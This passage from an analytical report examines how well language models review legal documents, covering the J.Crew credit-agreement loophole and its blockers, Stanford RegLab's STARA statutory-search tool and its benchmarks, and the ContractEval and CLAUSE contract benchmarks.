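| 21 | Definition of "Investment" | Counts a capital contribution as an investment | Makes the ban on investments broader |
| 35 | Section 1.02(e) | Lets J.Crew choose which exceptions cover a transaction, or part of one | Settles arguments about overlapping exceptions |
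| 70 | Section 7.02(c)(iv) | Allows $150 million into restricted subsidiaries that aren't guarantors | The money stays with companies that must obey the covenants |
| 71 | Section 7.02(n) | Allows $100 million of other investments | Has a limit |
| 72 | Section 7.02(t) | Lets those subsidiaries reinvest what they received | The loan parties spend nothing more |
| 75 | Section 7.05(e) | Allows disposals that the investment rules permit | Avoids banning what another section allows |
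| 77 | End of section 7.05 | Ends the lien on property that leaves the loan parties | Buyers want property without a lender's claim on it |

Torys describes the investment covenant as neither unusual nor particularly favorable to the borrower, so a search for unusual terms might not have flagged it. A word search would not have helped much either, since none of the three investment exceptions mentions trademarks or unrestricted subsidiaries. A RAG system asked whether the trademarks were safe could easily have retrieved none of the three.

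To find the danger, a reader has to map how value can move among the loan parties, the restricted subsidiaries that aren't guarantors and the unrestricted subsidiaries. Each exception allows transfers from one group to another, up to a dollar limit. The reader then has to work out how much value J.Crew could move from the loan parties to an unrestricted subsidiary by using every exception in full. Without clause (t), the maximum is $100 million under clause (n), less than a third of the trademarks' implied value. With clause (t), the $150 million meant to stay inside the restricted group can leave too, for a total of $250 million. Both limits could also grow with J.Crew's assets and an amount based on its earnings, so the true maximum might be higher.

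Once the map exists, a computer can do the sum instantly, but drawing the map correctly is hard. The reader must notice that a gift counts as an investment, that J.Crew may split one transfer between two exceptions, and that clause (t) sets no limit on where the money goes. A dollar limit also works only if the assets are valued accurately, and Drexel LeBow's *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* notes that intellectual property is hard to value and easy to undervalue.

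A reviewer can start from a loss the lenders fear, such as the trademarks ending up outside the restricted group, and work backward to the clauses that would permit it. This depends on someone thinking of the loss, but it is quicker than checking combinations of clauses with no particular loss in mind. The 21 investment exceptions alone form 1,330 groups of three, which would take a person about 222 hours at ten minutes each. A model could check them all, but nearly all are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list.

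### How common such weaknesses are

Ivashina and Vallee (2020), in *Weak Credit Covenants*, examined 1,240 credit agreements for leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. Clauses that weaken the covenants, such as exceptions, were as frequent as the covenants themselves. Their measures of contractual weakness, based on these clauses, explained how prices across the loan market reacted to J.Crew's restructuring. Investors had evidently not fully priced in the weakness until J.Crew showed what a borrower could do with it, although they had strong reasons to read the contracts and plenty of money to do so.

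However, lenders charged modestly higher interest on agreements with weaker covenants, so they were partly compensated for the risk. In 2020, Ivashina and Vallee interpreted this pattern as sophisticated borrowers exploiting complexity while investors chased high returns. The abstract of the journal version of *Weak Credit Covenants* omits that interpretation and says that the exceptions "qualify" covenants, where the earlier abstract said "weaken". Measures of this kind can identify loose agreements, but they can't show whether two exceptions in an agreement combine to create a route like J.Crew's.

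Other borrowers soon made similar transfers. According to King & Spalding, Revlon used provisions like J.Crew's to move assets out of its lenders' collateral, and Neiman Marcus used different ones to similar effect. Travelport moved intellectual property valued at $1.15 billion to unrestricted subsidiaries.

### Blockers and their gaps

Lenders responded with a protective clause known as a J.Crew blocker, which typically forbids the borrower to transfer intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. Orrick's *A “Trap Door” Intact* (2020) found that most blockers targeted J.Crew's particular steps and still left borrowers other ways to move important assets.

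A blocker's wording can make it ineffective. One clause in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, bars a subsidiary from becoming unrestricted if it owns material intellectual property "at the time of designation". A subsidiary that owned none at that time would pass, and that clause alone would not stop it from receiving the trademarks the next day. The clause also exempts transactions with a genuine business purpose. CreditSights, a credit research firm, warns that a promised blocker is often so heavily qualified that it may give no protection. Octus' *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* rated blockers in European leveraged loans from 2025 and put only about 10% in the "Good" category.

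Even a sound blocker may cover only the last step of a transfer like J.Crew's. The law firm Cahill (2025) reports that most new broadly syndicated loans in the first half of 2025 had some version of the standard protections, but generally not the "Pluralsight" version, which extends the J.Crew blocker to subsidiaries that don't guarantee the loan. In J.Crew's agreement, the lien ended when the trademarks reached such a subsidiary. Most of these loans also lacked the "Envision" clause, which stops borrowers from using general baskets like clause (n) to invest in unrestricted subsidiaries. Both clauses, like the J.Crew blocker, are named after borrowers, so an overseer who searches for blockers is checking for routes that someone has already used.

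Some lenders may leave the route open on purpose. *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) compares new loans before and after two deals. In J.Crew's "dropdown", the borrower moved collateral to a subsidiary and borrowed against it again. In the mattress maker Serta Simmons's 2020 "uptier", some lenders got a claim that ranked ahead of the others. New loans quickly began to block uptiers, but the share open to a dropdown changed little, although new loans did begin to protect intellectual property specifically. Buccola and Nini suggest that the freedom to pledge collateral again may be valuable, for example if it keeps a struggling company alive. A tool that flags every dropdown route may therefore flag some terms that lenders knowingly accepted.

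### Tests of language models

No published test appears to have asked a language model to find a route like J.Crew's in a complete credit agreement, though existing tests cover parts of that task.

Models can recognize a J.Crew blocker, a clause meant to prevent this harm. LegalBench includes a task that shows a model a clause and asks whether it is one. In *Chain of Logic* (2024), GPT-3.5, an old model, got 87.0% of these right when asked plainly and 94.4% with the best prompting method, but only 42.6% with another prompt that, like the plain one, gave no examples. The task supplies both the clause and the rule, so the model doesn't have to search for provisions or combine them.

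Newer studies use whole documents but simpler questions. The credit-agreement questions in *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) are mostly factual, such as the new maturity date of a loan to the generator maker Generac. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four open-weight models look for numerical covenant limits, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings, in 15,600 annual reports and the loan contracts attached to some of them. Software picked out passages, typically 12% of a document, and the models read them one at a time. All four models missed the limit in an estimated one in eight filings that stated one. Gun sampled 16 of these shared misses and traced them all to rules the models had in common, such as which passages the software chose. None occurred because the models overlooked a qualifying clause in a passage they were given.

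That design could not find J.Crew's route even with perfect models, because no single passage contains it. Asking several models and relying on their agreement would not help, because they would all read the same fragments.

The closest test of reasoning across clauses concerns life insurance. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) gave three models 58 scenarios and asked how each contract would treat them. All three models were right in 48.8% of the 580 pairs of contract and scenario, and two of the three were right in another 35.0%. The most common error was to treat a claim as denied when the contract had no clause on the subject. A policy without a drug exclusion still pays the standard death benefit. The same error would be dangerous with a loan agreement, because a borrower may generally do whatever no covenant forbids. J.Crew's lenders would also have had to think of the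 scenarios themselves, whereas the benchmark supplied them. Researchers also test models by planting contradictions in contracts, but J.Crew's clauses were consistent with each other.

A test on J.Crew's own agreement would prove little now, because lawyers have written so much about it that a model could answer from memory. Researchers could instead take agreements whose borrowers found a route only after a model's training ended, and check whether the model finds it from the text alone. There are many deals to draw on. By the third quarter of 2025, CreditSights' *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* had counted 148 of the same broad type as J.Crew's, 33 of which ended in bankruptcy. The test would still miss any route that no borrower had yet used.

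## STARA: searching a whole legal code for one kind of provision

J.Crew's lenders would have had to read several clauses together to see the danger. Many overseers have the simpler problem of finding every example of a known kind of provision in a text too long to read. In 1982 the US Department of Justice tried to count the federal crimes, hoping to persuade Congress to revise the criminal code. After two years its lawyers had only a rough estimate of 3,000. The US Code, the official collection of federal statutes, now contains about 33 million words, and many crimes appear outside the title on criminal law.

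Lawyers call a list of every provision on a subject a statutory survey. *What Is the Law?*, a 2025 paper by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a tool that compiles these surveys automatically. STARA searches an entire legal code for provisions on a given subject. Its developers work at RegLab, a Stanford University group that studies regulation and works with government agencies.

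### How a search works

STARA first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one sits in the hierarchy, which has eight levels in one section of US immigration law. For the US Code, the software follows structural tags in the official electronic files. For codes without tags, it looks for text patterns that mark numbering, definitions and cross-references. It then joins short neighboring units and splits long ones to get passages of about 1,000 words. In the developers' experiments, passages under 100 words often gave the language model too little context, and passages over 2,000 words were too complex for it.

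The software then attaches up to four things to each passage:

- the headings above it in the hierarchy
- the definitions that apply to its terms
- the opening words of any sentence that the passage continues
- any later text that changes its meaning

Some of this text comes from distant sections, which the software finds using cross-references and scope rules. For example, section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41", so STARA attaches those definitions to every passage in chapter 41 that uses the terms.

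Surani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 2018 law that set up a federal development finance corporation. One paragraph of it begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and goes on to mention the transfer of agencies and staff "to the Corporation". This is a sentence fragment that doesn't mention a duty to report. STARA adds the opening words of the sentence, which require the President to send a reorganization plan to congressional committees within 120 days, and the definitions of "Corporation" and of the committees. These additions make it clear that the fragment is part of a report owed to Congress. An ordinary RAG system instead supplied two neighboring passages and left out the opening words that create the duty.

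To start a search, the user describes the kind of provision wanted, gives examples if possible, and lists the details to extract, such as the penalty for a crime. A language model turns the description into longer instructions with step-by-step criteria. An optional filter then saves computing costs by discarding every passage that contains none of a broad set of keywords, which usually leaves several thousand candidates. Finally, a language model judges each remaining passage separately, giving a yes or no, its reasons, and the details the user asked for. The developers used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards.

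In the last two steps, a keyword filter selects candidate provisions and the model checks what they mean. For example, a Kentucky statute provides that an executive director "shall report to the secretary". A filter for mandatory reports keeps that sentence because it contains "report", but the model rejects it because the sentence names the director's boss and does not require a document.

### Three tests against human lists

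To measure recall, the developers used three lists that people had already compiled as the correct answers. The list of federal crimes came from a 2019 project by the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, two research organizations, which had searched the Code for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". The list of reports that agencies owe to Congress came from the Clerk of the House of Representatives, who publishes one every year. The list of San Francisco's boards and commissions came from the City Attorney's Office. It had 134 entries, but only 111 met the office's own definition of a commission.

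For the two federal tasks, the developers removed from each list any provisions that Congress had since repealed or moved, then checked whether STARA had flagged the sections that remained. For San Francisco, they checked whether it had found the text that established each commission. They read every apparent miss and dropped it from the list if the entry was wrong. They could not use the lists to measure precision, because a correct hit that the compilers had overlooked would count as an error. Instead, for each task, they drew 50 hits at random and judged them by hand.

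| Task | On the human list | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Reports owed to Congress (sections) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The precision of 0.98 for crimes means 49 of the 50 sampled hits were right. With a sample that small, the true precision could be as low as about 0.89.

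The recall of 0.998 means STARA missed about three of the crimes that earlier researchers had found by searching for standard phrases. A crime in unusual wording may be missing from both their list and STARA's results, in which case it isn't counted as a miss. Surani and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method assumes that the gaps in the human lists are unrelated to STARA's gaps, but the compilers and STARA both used keywords.

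The human lists were incomplete. About a quarter of the crimes that STARA found were not on the 2019 list, and almost four in five of the sections that require reports to Congress were not on the Clerk's list. STARA doesn't merge duplicates, so its totals can be too high. An early version of the paper reported 2,305 crimes instead of 1,983 because it counted some sections more than once.

The developers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the crimes task, the same language model with plain text and basic instructions had a recall of 0.990 but a precision of 0.58, because it is easy to spot text that looks like a criminal statute but harder to tell a crime from a civil penalty or a disciplinary rule. Better instructions raised precision to 0.76, and adding the opening words and later qualifications of each sentence raised it to 0.96. The basic version correctly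 extracted the forbidden conduct, the severity and the penalty for 28% of the provisions, and the full system did so for 76%. An overseer can therefore rely more on the full system's list of crimes than on its description of each one.

STARA did better than human searchers on the San Francisco task. Two city employees spent about two hours looking for commissions in the Administrative Code, and one found 21 of the 35 known ones while the other found 30. STARA searched the whole municipal code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes. The search cost $0.86 in computing, and the developers estimate that doing it by hand would cost about $3,000 in staff time.

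### Research agents and Westlaw on the crimes task

Surani and colleagues gave the crimes task to three other products. Two were the Deep Research agents from OpenAI and Google, which search the web and write reports. The third was a survey tool from Westlaw, one of the two dominant legal research services. They ran each product three times and kept the run with the highest recall.

| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
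|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 0.89 | 0.144 |
| Westlaw | 113 | 0.42 | 0.072 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 0.88 | 0.044 |

STARA found about seven times as many provisions as the best of the others. The paper's text puts the ratio at 17, but its counts give seven, which is also the figure on Surani and colleagues' project page. Westlaw's tool cited 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of its results, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

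The research agents follow a single line of inquiry, collect some sources and summarize them, whereas STARA applies the same question to each of thousands of passages. The comparison is therefore better evidence about method than about the underlying models. The agents also date from early 2025. A current agent might do far better if it had a copy of the Code and instructions to go through it section by section, but it would then be using STARA's method.

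### San Francisco's 528 reports

San Francisco used STARA to find laws it might want to repeal. City laws require departments to write reports for legislators and other officials, but nobody had a full list of these requirements. RegLab and the City Attorney's Office searched the municipal code and resolutions, about 16 million words, and found 528 required reports (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*). The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by about 10%.

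The City Attorney's Office then asked the departments which reports were obsolete, which could be simpler, and which still served a purpose. This led to a proposed 351-page ordinance that would delete or merge 36% of the reporting requirements the city could amend, or at most about 190 of the 528. The affected reports include one every two years on newspaper racks and a set of quarterly reports, required by an 80-year-old provision, from a redevelopment agency that already reported elsewhere. Several overlapping housing reports would be merged into one. City Attorney David Chiu said the city would probably never have undertaken the project without STARA, given the length of its code.

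The software found the provisions, and people who knew the programs decided what to cut. The proposal is also a long omnibus text of the kind overseers struggle to check. A deletion that removed a report residents rely on would look much like the many others.

### How the definition changes the score

San Francisco and RegLab had to agree on what counts as a report, and that definition can affect the results more than the software does. In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (2026), Ho, Karthik and colleagues ran STARA on the statutes of all 50 states, more than 500 million words, and found 47,305 possible reporting requirements. They counted only formal written reports of some length that a state executive body must send to state officials or publish. For this project, they did not attach definitions, parent provisions or cross-references to the passages.

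Ho and colleagues checked the results against California's own database of required reports. STARA matched 79.5% of the 2,124 entries. However, 77 entries pointed to sections missing from the text they had searched, and 216 concerned reports from courts, local governments and other bodies that the definition excluded. Without those entries, recall was 92.2%. A broader definition and a wider keyword filter raised it to 97.1%, measured on a slightly longer list, but also increased the number of hits for California from about 3,800 to more than 14,000, many of them routine exchanges of information. State agencies had already complained that earlier lists were too long, so they kept the narrower definition.

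These figures don't show that one version of the tool was better, because an auditor who must not miss a report would accept 14,000 hits and an office with two staff members would not. Any recall figure for a statutory survey also depends on who wrote the definition and who decided which misses to count.

### LaborBench: fifty states and an official answer key

LaborBench asks finer questions than the three original tests, which each used a single legal code and mostly asked whether a provision belonged to a broad category. It covers 50 codes and is built from a yearly US Department of Labor publication that compares the states' unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen lawyers spend around six months on each edition, which runs to 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the tables into questions, such as whether a claimant can have state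 income tax withheld from benefits. Some of the tables list only the states that have a certain rule. For those, they wrote a yes-or-no question for every state and took a state's absence from the table as a no. If the Department's lawyers had mistakenly left a state out, the test's answer for that state was therefore wrong.

Hariri and Ho also published StateCodes, a collection of the statutes of all 50 states and the regulations of 45. They used it to test five models, including 2024 versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, with several RAG methods. The best combination answered 71.6% of the questions correctly, and the average was 65.6%. Reading the law was a bigger problem than finding it. In a sample of 30 answers, the five retrieved passages included the right section in 93% of cases, but the model cited it in only 73%. For example, Gemini described Colorado's threshold for counting as an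 employer as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, although the two laws have nearly identical wording.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions to STARA, to Westlaw's survey tool and to a similar tool from Lexis, Westlaw's main competitor.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
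| Lexis | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| STARA, after corrections to the official answers | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, and Lexis's missed most of the provisions. When the researchers asked the Lexis tool about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

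#### Errors in the official tables

STARA answered yes 181 times where the official tables implied no. Afane and colleagues checked all 181 against the statutes and found STARA was right in 135. The largest group of these concerned when a state may forgive an overpayment. For California, the Department listed financial hardship as the only ground. The statute also allows the state to forgive the debt if recovering it would be unfair, or if an employer induced the overpayment. For Michigan, the official tables omitted nine provisions across 31 questions.

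Many of the omissions probably result from varied wording and from relevant text that appears in definitions and cross-references. Some corrections are debatable. For instance, Afane and colleagues credited Minnesota with a self-employment program because it runs a program they considered equivalent.

The corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but Afane and colleagues published no corrected scores for the other tools. Westlaw's tool answered yes in 596 cases where the tables implied no, and checking them all would have taken too long. STARA's 92% and Westlaw's 58% therefore come from different answer keys. Westlaw's tool answered yes so often that it probably got many of the 135 corrected questions right too. If it got all of them right, its score would rise by about eight points, to 66%. Lexis's tool rarely answered yes, so the same corrections could lower its score.

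STARA would almost certainly still lead. On three questions, Afane and colleagues checked the extra yes answers of all three tools and confirmed 7 of STARA's 9, 3 of Lexis's 8 and 5 of Westlaw's 47. But the fair comparison is 83% against 58% and 64%. The 92% is also somewhat generous because nobody rechecked the questions that both STARA and the Department had answered with a no, so a provision that both missed still counts as a correct answer.

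Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters of input, while STARA and Lexis's tool received the full background to each question, sometimes more than 1,500 characters. In one example pair of prompts in the paper, STARA and Lexis's tool are asked about drug and alcohol rules, but Westlaw's tool is asked which employers count when a worker loses benefits for gross misconduct. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, part of Westlaw's score reflects answers to the wrong question.

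Afane and colleagues also give inconsistent baseline scores. They report 70% accuracy for ordinary RAG in the abstract and 66% in their table. For a tool that always answers yes, they give an F1 score of 0.73 in the text and 0.67 in the table. The table's score for the "best performing" RAG model matches the average of all RAG combinations in Hariri and Ho. Against the best combination, STARA's lead is about 11 points instead of 17. STARA's precision, recall and error counts also imply that only about 40% of the official answers were yes. A tool that always answered no would therefore be about 60% accurate, more than Westlaw and only slightly less than Lexis.

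RegLab researchers built STARA and carried out all of these tests, and no independent group appears to have repeated them.

### A misread definition and a missing passage

One of STARA's errors concerned Wyoming. To qualify for unemployment benefits, a worker must have earned enough during a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. Many states also have an alternative base period, often the four most recent quarters, for people who earned too little in the standard one. LaborBench asks which states offer an alternative base period.

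Wyoming's statute defines the base period in the usual way and then adds "or any other twelve (12) month period specified by commission regulation". STARA answered yes, on the grounds that these words authorize alternative calculations. They let the state's commission choose a different period, but they help a worker who falls short under the standard one only if the commission has issued a regulation that does so. STARA found the relevant sentence but treated the commission's power as an entitlement for workers, and because it had searched only the statutes, it could not check whether such a regulation existed.

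Afane and colleagues could catch this error because STARA cited the section and gave its reasons. They attributed 44 of the 181 disputed answers to faulty reasoning. Many of these involved old rules still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. The question included no instruction on whether to count expired rules.

Errors from the keyword filter are harder to catch because the discarded passages never appear in the results. STARA missed 69 provisions on LaborBench, 24 of them on two questions. One asked whether a state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. States word these rules in many ways, and the filter sometimes discarded the relevant passage before it reached the model. In California, the filter for reports looked for 16 words or parts of words, such as "report", "submit" and "audit", and it lost 27 of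 the 1,831 known reports. It would also lose a hypothetical duty to "furnish the Legislature with an annual account of its spending", which contains none of the 16. Users can turn the filter off, but the search then takes longer and costs more.

### From a known kind of provision to an unfamiliar bill

On the crimes task, STARA raised few false alarms. If 2% of its 1,983 hits were wrong, it wrongly flagged about 40 of the more than 50,000 other sections in the US Code, or fewer than one in a thousand. At that rate, searching a bill with 1,000 provisions would produce about one false alarm, and a legislative aide could check the results in an evening. The rate would be higher for provisions that are harder to recognize. On LaborBench, STARA wrongly answered yes to about one in 20 of the questions whose correct answer was no, even after the corrections.

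A bill also differs from the codes STARA searches. Editors have already put a code in order, while many provisions in a bill are instructions for changing it. The invented drilling amendment only strikes a few words from section 14(c), so searching the bill for provisions on who pays for spills would miss it. Searching the code would return section 14(c) with or without the amendment, since both versions cover who pays. To catch the change, someone would have to apply the bill's amendments to the code, run the search on the old and new versions, and compare the details the model extracted from each. That comparison would depend on extraction, which was STARA's weakest result on the crimes task. Surani and colleagues suggest that legislative staff could use such tools to see how a bill would affect existing law, but they report no test of this.

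STARA can also miss effects that depend on several provisions. Ho and colleagues note that their version extracts details from one section at a time, so if one section requires a report and another repeals the requirement, the report can still appear as active. A search like this would have found each of J.Crew's investment exceptions if someone had asked for them, but would not have connected them.

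None of the tests measured whether a model can judge which provisions matter. The Federal Reserve must still report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, although the government stopped producing them for circulation years ago. A search for reports owed to Congress returns this duty along with thousands of others, and nothing in the statute's wording shows that it is obsolete. In Maryland, staff at four agencies reviewed their own reporting requirements and marked nearly 20% for removal or merging. They knew which programs had closed and which reports duplicated others.

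An overseer could try to turn an open-ended review into many targeted searches, one for each kind of provision worth worrying about. The computing is cheap, but at the error rate of the crimes task, 50 searches of a 1,000-provision bill would produce about 40 false alarms, and the aide with four hours can check only 24 flags. Someone would also have to write a description for each of the 50 searches.

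## Contract benchmarks: known clause types and planted defects

The tests of STARA used statutes, but researchers have been testing models on contracts for longer, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of documents and questions with an answer key. In the older contract benchmarks, the model gets a type of clause, or a statement about the contract, and has to find or judge the relevant text. This is targeted search on a small scale. In some newer ones, researchers plant errors or harmful changes in a contract and check whether the model notices them. That is closer to open-ended review, since nobody tells the model which clause to look at.

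### Three benchmarks from 2021 to 2023

The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, or CUAD (Hendrycks et al., 2021), contains 510 real commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked every passage that belonged to one of 41 types, such as caps on liability or rights to audit the other party's books. A model gets a contract and a question about one type, and must copy out the passage that answers it or report that there is none. Lawyers do this by hand when a client wants to buy a company and needs to know what its contracts say.

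ContractNLI, which Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning published the same year, uses nondisclosure agreements, in which a party promises to keep information secret. It pairs every agreement with the same 17 statements. For each statement, the model decides whether the agreement supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Koreeda and Manning noted that exceptions and negation make this hard. An agreement might ban copying in one clause and allow backup copies in another, and a model that misses the second clause will get the answer wrong.

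LegalBench (2023), the source of the J.Crew blocker task, collects many short tests from different contributors. In one, the model must decide whether an insurance policy covers a claim, and in another, whether a clause in a privacy policy matches a description of what an app does. These tasks give the model the text it must judge, so they test interpretation, not search.

### ContractEval: 19 models and 41 types of clause

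*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four proprietary and 15 open-weight models on the 102 contracts in the CUAD test set. It calls the 41 clause types risk categories, although one of them is the name of the contract. Each model got the full contract and was told to act as a junior legal assistant and return only the sentences that answer the question, or "no related clause" if there were none. That phrase is the right answer to about 70% of the questions. An answer that covers only part of the passage the experts marked counts as a miss.

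The best F1 score was 0.644, from GPT-4.1 mini. Liu and colleagues also report the F2 score, which works like F1 but gives recall more weight. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then

1 ÷ F1 = (1 ÷ *P* + 1 ÷ *R*) ÷ 2

1 ÷ F2 = (1 ÷ *P* + 4 ÷ *R*) ÷ 5

and the two scores together determine both quantities. GPT-4.1 has an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which gives a precision of about 60% and a recall of about 69%. The table shows the same calculation for other models, next to the rate at which each one answered "no related clause" when the contract had one.

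| Model | F1 | Precision (calculated) | Recall (calculated) | Wrong "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 59% | 70% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 60% | 69% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 0.540 | 59% | 49% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 45% | 62% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 38% | 71% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ, a compressed version | 0.475 | 73% | 35% | 30.6% |

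The last column must be a share of the cases that contain a clause. Those are only 30% of all cases, so if the compressed Qwen model's 30.6% were a share of all cases, the model would never have found a clause, but it found about a third of them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 29% of the clauses, but it wrongly reported that there was none in only 1% of cases. In its other misses, it returned incomplete or wrong text. An overseer who looks up that text in the contract may still find the clause next to it, but if the model answers "no related clause", nothing prompts her to look.

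A model can also have a low rate of silent misses because it nearly always returns something. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, never wrongly answered "no related clause", which Liu and colleagues call impressive. But its F1 of 0.188 and F2 of 0.246 imply that it returned text for about 85% of the questions that had no answer in the contract. GPT-4.1 returned text for about 20% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro for nearly half.

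Scores vary greatly by clause type. GPT-4.1 mini reached an F1 of about 0.9 on the parties to the contract and the governing law, which nearly every contract states in a familiar way. It scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Rare types have few examples among 102 contracts, so each of those low scores may rest on a handful of clauses. They are still discouraging, since a client would care far more about uncapped liability than about which state's law applies.

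Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models approach the level of junior legal assistants. They did not test any junior legal assistants.

### CLAUSE: 23,955 planted defects

In a dispute between the builder Perini and a casino, the omission of one clause, a waiver of consequential damages, led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract fee. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Better Call CLAUSE* to argue that tests should include flaws like this. Their benchmark, CLAUSE, contains 23,955 alterations across 7,514 contracts, 4,711 based on CUAD and 2,803 on ContractNLI.

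The alterations fall into two classes. An in-text contradiction makes two parts of the contract conflict, for example if section 4 requires payment in 30 days and section 9 requires it in 60. A legal contradiction makes the contract conflict with a statute, regulation or precedent. Both classes are divided into the same five kinds.

| Kind | What the alteration does | In-text | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
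| Ambiguity | Adds vague wording that can bear several meanings | 2,417 | 2,472 |
| Omission | Removes a necessary term or clause | 2,498 | 2,111 |
| Misaligned terminology | Uses a defined term inconsistently or against its legal meaning | 2,636 | 2,864 |
| Structural flaw | Breaks the order of the contract or its cross-references | 2,540 | 1,349 |
| Inconsistency | Makes two obligations or terms incompatible | 2,357 | 2,711 |

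Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, made the alterations. The researchers prompted it to take a role such as compliance officer or legal editor, choose a suitable place in the contract, and change the text there. It also recorded the original wording, the new wording, and the clause or law that the new wording contradicts. Gemini then checked each alteration against the relevant clauses, or against legal sources that software had collected from the web, and answered yes or no to whether the change was a strong and meaningful contradiction. The researchers kept only the alterations that got a yes.

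One legal expert then confirmed that the categories reflect real problems. After that, three researchers in language processing judged 13,275 alterations and accepted 98.58% of them, with almost perfect agreement. Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe this number as a quarter of the dataset, though it is more than half of the alterations they list. The high acceptance rate shows that educated readers can see the contradictions when someone points them out. It is weaker evidence that a lawyer would find the flaws serious, because no lawyer is reported to have checked the alterations one by one.

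#### Does the contract contain a discrepancy?

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 on three tasks. In the simplest, the model says whether a document contains any discrepancy. The test includes both altered and original contracts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best results. On CUAD contracts with legal ambiguities, it flagged 91.8% of the altered ones, which sounds like a tool that an overseer could use. Its precision was 48.7% and its accuracy 48.1%. These three figures are enough to work out how often it flagged the contracts that nobody had altered. As before, *b* is the share of altered documents, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of wrong flags. Precision is *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), and

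accuracy = *rb* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*).

Solving the two equations gives a *b* of about 0.495 and an *f* of about 0.95, so among 1,000 contracts, about 495 are altered and 505 are not. Gemini flags 454 of the altered contracts and 478 of the unaltered ones. Its precision is 454 ÷ 932, or 48.7%, and it classifies 481 of the 1,000 correctly.

Answering "yes" every time gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.5%, for an F1 score of 2 × 0.495 ÷ 1.495, or 0.66. Gemini scored 0.637, and the other models scored lower.

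| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Original contracts flagged (calculated) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" every time | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | about 95% | 48.7% | 0.637 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | about 74% | 50.4% | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.4% | about 88% | 43.5% | 0.535 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.6% | about 82% | 36.4% | 0.412 |

None of the four models could tell an altered contract from an original. GPT-4o mini flagged the originals far more often than the altered ones. Guessing would have produced equal rates, so some other difference between the two sets of files, or in how the files reached the model, probably influenced its answers.

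The question itself may also be part of the problem, because a yes-or-no answer about a whole contract doesn't show whether the model found a real mistake or guessed. The originals are real commercial contracts, and real contracts contain mistakes. If a model answers "yes" because it noticed a wrong cross-reference in the original, CLAUSE counts the answer as an error.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues infer that the ContractNLI documents are harder because scores were lower on them, but for legal inconsistencies most of the drop comes from the mix of files. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 on that test fell from 0.638 on CUAD to 0.519 on ContractNLI. By the same calculation, only about a third of the ContractNLI files were altered, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 0.51, compared with 0.66 on CUAD. Gemini did slightly better than chance on ContractNLI, flagging 95.8% of the altered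 files and about 88% of the others.

#### What kind of discrepancy, and where?

In the second task, the model classifies a document as having an in-text contradiction, a contradiction with the law, or none. The researchers used only altered documents, so "none" is never correct. The two contradiction classes have almost the same number of files, so guessing between them would be right about half the time. On CUAD, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 47 to 52% of the documents, depending on the kind of alteration. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best single result, 73.3% on inconsistencies in ContractNLI files.

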